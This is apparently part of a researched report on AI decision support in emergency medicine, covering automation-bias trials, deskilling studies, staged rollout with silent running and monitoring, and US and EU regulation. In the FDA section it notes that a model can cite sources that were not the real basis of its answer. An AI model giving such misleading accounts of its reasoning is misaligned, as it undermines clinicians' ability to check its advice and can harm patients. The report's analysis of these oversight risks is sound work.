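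Trust can also depend on local evidence. *Barriers to and Facilitators of Technology Adoption in Emergency Departments* (Lee, Ramasamy and Subbarao, 2025) describes interviews and surveys with 14 Japanese doctors who used an AI warning for aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. The doctors worried about alert fatigue and system failure, but trusted the tool more because its data matched the illnesses they saw locally.

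### What flexible advice changes

Language models could fix several of the problems in the first table. Doctors in Leuven usually overrode warnings about prescribing two anticoagulants together because they were switching the patient from one to the other. A model can suppress this warning when the notes include a plan such as "stop heparin once apixaban starts", and display it when they don't. It can also hold back a sepsis alert when it detects that the doctor already suspects sepsis, and comment on a plan the clinician has just written, as AI Consult does.

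This flexibility also makes a model harder to test. A hospital can test a rule on every combination of its few inputs, but it can't test a model on every note a doctor might write. Reviewers can only sample the advice and estimate an error rate. If they find nothing dangerous in 300 samples, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean two dangerous suggestions a day in a department that sees 200 patients.

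Good explanations do not solve this problem and may make it worse. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of language models as medical advisers, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

### When doctors follow wrong advice

Two randomised trials measured automation bias by planting errors in a language model's advice. In the trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Despite the course, physicians whose version of the advice contained serious errors did significantly worse than those whose version was sound.

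However, both groups had AI, so those with the flawed version may have scored lower partly because they missed the benefit of good advice. Measuring how far wrong advice lowered doctors' performance below their usual standard would require a third group without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to reduce over-reliance on AI advice among 72 physicians trained in AI. In three of their six cases, the advice from GPT-5.1 contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method should work best on errors that the other models can detect. If they make the same error, a green light would make the wrong advice more convincing.

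Doctors do not follow advice blindly. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who saw no support for the model's answer in its sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the study had no control group that only got a second look at each question. Still, the result casts doubt on the common view that showing sources is a sufficient safeguard.

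The average benefit in this study depended on how often the model was right when it and the doctor disagreed. In 171 decisions the model was right and the doctor wrong, and doctors switched to the model's answer in 64% of them. In 48 decisions the doctor was right and the model wrong, and doctors gave up their own answer in 35% of them. At those rates, the advice would do more good than harm as long as the model was right in more than about 36% of such disagreements. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in an emergency department, leaving a heart attack untreated because of wrong advice does more harm than ordering a needless blood test.

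Doctors also ignore good advice, as they did in Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), the trial that supplied the diagnostic scores Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison. But in a later randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, though they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

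Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared specialists' notes with and without a chatbot's assistance. A computer classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the specialists did not copy the model's text. This test would not detect a few cases where a doctor accepted a wrong suggestion.

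None of these trials put doctors under the pressure of a busy emergency shift. Doctors in Haifa opened Shaked less as their shifts went on, so its advice had fewer chances to mislead them. Doctors would see the advice more often if it appeared automatically, so a hospital that moves from a button to a pop-up should check again for automation bias.

### Loss of skill

The best evidence on whether AI weakens doctors' own skills comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a Polish study in which doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted such software and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

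*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI use and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, but after it was removed their rate did not differ significantly from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

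The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, the adjusted interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the fall in the Polish clinics. Most of the doctors had also used the software for only about 100 to 300 procedures. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for loss of skill.

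Spotting growths on a screen is a narrow task, and nobody knows how well these results apply to emergency diagnosis. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may stop forming their own list of diagnoses, but it relies largely on opinion pieces and surveys. The Kenyan officers seemed to improve instead, since their records triggered fewer red alerts at the first check as the study went on. A department could test whether its doctors' own skills are changing by having them assess a few cases each month without AI.

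### A staged introduction

A department should first run the system on its own patients without showing clinicians the advice. This can reveal whether the advice is wrong, late or something clinicians already know. Figures from another hospital are a poor substitute because thresholds can vary between hospitals, as they did for the revised Epic sepsis model. Recording when clinicians began tests or treatment shows how much warning the system would have given.

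Silent running doesn't have to take long. Estimating sensitivity to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 60 true cases. If 2% of patients have the condition, that is 3,000 visits, or about two weeks in a department with 200 patients a day. For a language model, doctors also have to review a sample of the advice. The model must use only information that was in the record at the time. Otherwise, it may look accurate because it repeats doctors' suspicions, as the original Epic model did.

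**A limit on alerts.** Staff should agree on how many alerts they can handle before they see the results, or they may accept whatever number the system produces. In the same department, a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would issue about 23 alerts a day, three of them correct. Suppose staff can examine eight. If a higher threshold gave 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity (invented figures), there would be about eight alerts, two or three of them correct. The department would miss less than one more true case a day and avoid about 14 false alarms.

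The limit should cover every alert in the department, so a new one may have to replace an old one. The Dutch intensive care trial supports this, since staff gave fewer dangerous drug combinations after the hospitals kept only the warnings that mattered.

The next step is a small live study that shows the advice to a few clinicians for several weeks and follows the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. The Haifa researchers used this guideline and found within four weeks that doctors were abandoning the software. The study should record use by hour of shift, time per visit, the advice that doctors rejected and their reasons. It should also measure the time until patients receive urgent drugs, which might have revealed the problem in Pittsburgh sooner. At Penda, seeing the alerts changed little on its own, which suggests including coaching from the start.

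If clinicians use the system and it seems safe, a group of hospitals can run a cluster-randomised trial to test whether patients do better. The Swiss trial's crossover design is a good model. The Leeds study is a reason to give the comparison departments any new form or training too, so that the software's advice is the only difference. Enrolling mainly higher-risk patients would keep the trial to a manageable size.

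**Monitoring and withdrawal.** A system that succeeds in a trial may later stop working. Rochester's cephalosporin warning stayed in use after the evidence no longer supported it, and the reminders to prescribe fewer antibiotics showed no effect in studies lasting two years or more. The hospital should write down in advance when it would switch the system off, for example if the share of correct alerts stays below an agreed level for two months, or if the advice contributes to a serious injury. A new version of the underlying model should go back to silent running. Switching the advice off in randomly chosen weeks would show whether it still makes a difference.

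### The cost of waiting

If a system works, every month of testing leaves some patients without its benefit. Judging by the study period, San Diego's two emergency departments treated about 2,700 patients with sepsis a year. If COMPOSER lowers mortality by 1.9 percentage points, a year's delay there would lead to about 50 more deaths. At the lower end of the interval, the figure would be eight, and if other changes explain the improvement, it would be zero.

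Some AI support works. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, in which doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for doctors without it. AI support also cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Screening programmes that delay adopting it miss this benefit, although the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

These figures are a reason to test quickly, but not to skip testing, because a harmful system also causes deaths. Silent running adds no delay if it starts while the hospital is still negotiating the contract. A hospital that can introduce a system in only a few wards at a time can choose the order of the wards at random, and so run a stepped-wedge trial during the rollout.

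Hospitals can also begin with uses where an error does less harm. Searching old records and giving feedback after the visit both leave time for someone to check the result.

### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. *FDA's Clinical Decision Support Software (2026)* gives the Food and Drug Administration's current interpretation of that law. It replaced a 2022 version on January 6, 2026, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. To qualify for the exemption, software must work with medical information, not analyse medical images or signals, support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional check the basis for its recommendations.

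The part of FDA's guidance that matters most to emergency departments is its position on software for urgent decisions, which is unclear. The 2022 version excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. The 2026 version dropped that condition from its list, but lawyers disagree about how much this changed. An article in the National Law Review notes that at least one passage still excludes such software and suggests that FDA may have left it in by mistake. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, argues that time-critical tools remain devices because several of the guidance's own examples treat them that way.

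A company that sells a sepsis or stroke alert should therefore not assume that the alert is exempt. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance does not mention artificial intelligence, so a language model has to meet the same criteria as a rule-based alert. The hardest criterion to meet may be that professionals can check the basis for a recommendation, since a model can show sources that were not the reason for its answer.

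The European Union's AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients among its high-risk uses. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, including emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

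The 2024 Act counted medical devices among those products, so a triage program that is also a medical device might fall under either date. Its developer would be safer planning for the earlier date. Neither the American nor the European rules require a hospital to show that its patients do better with the software.
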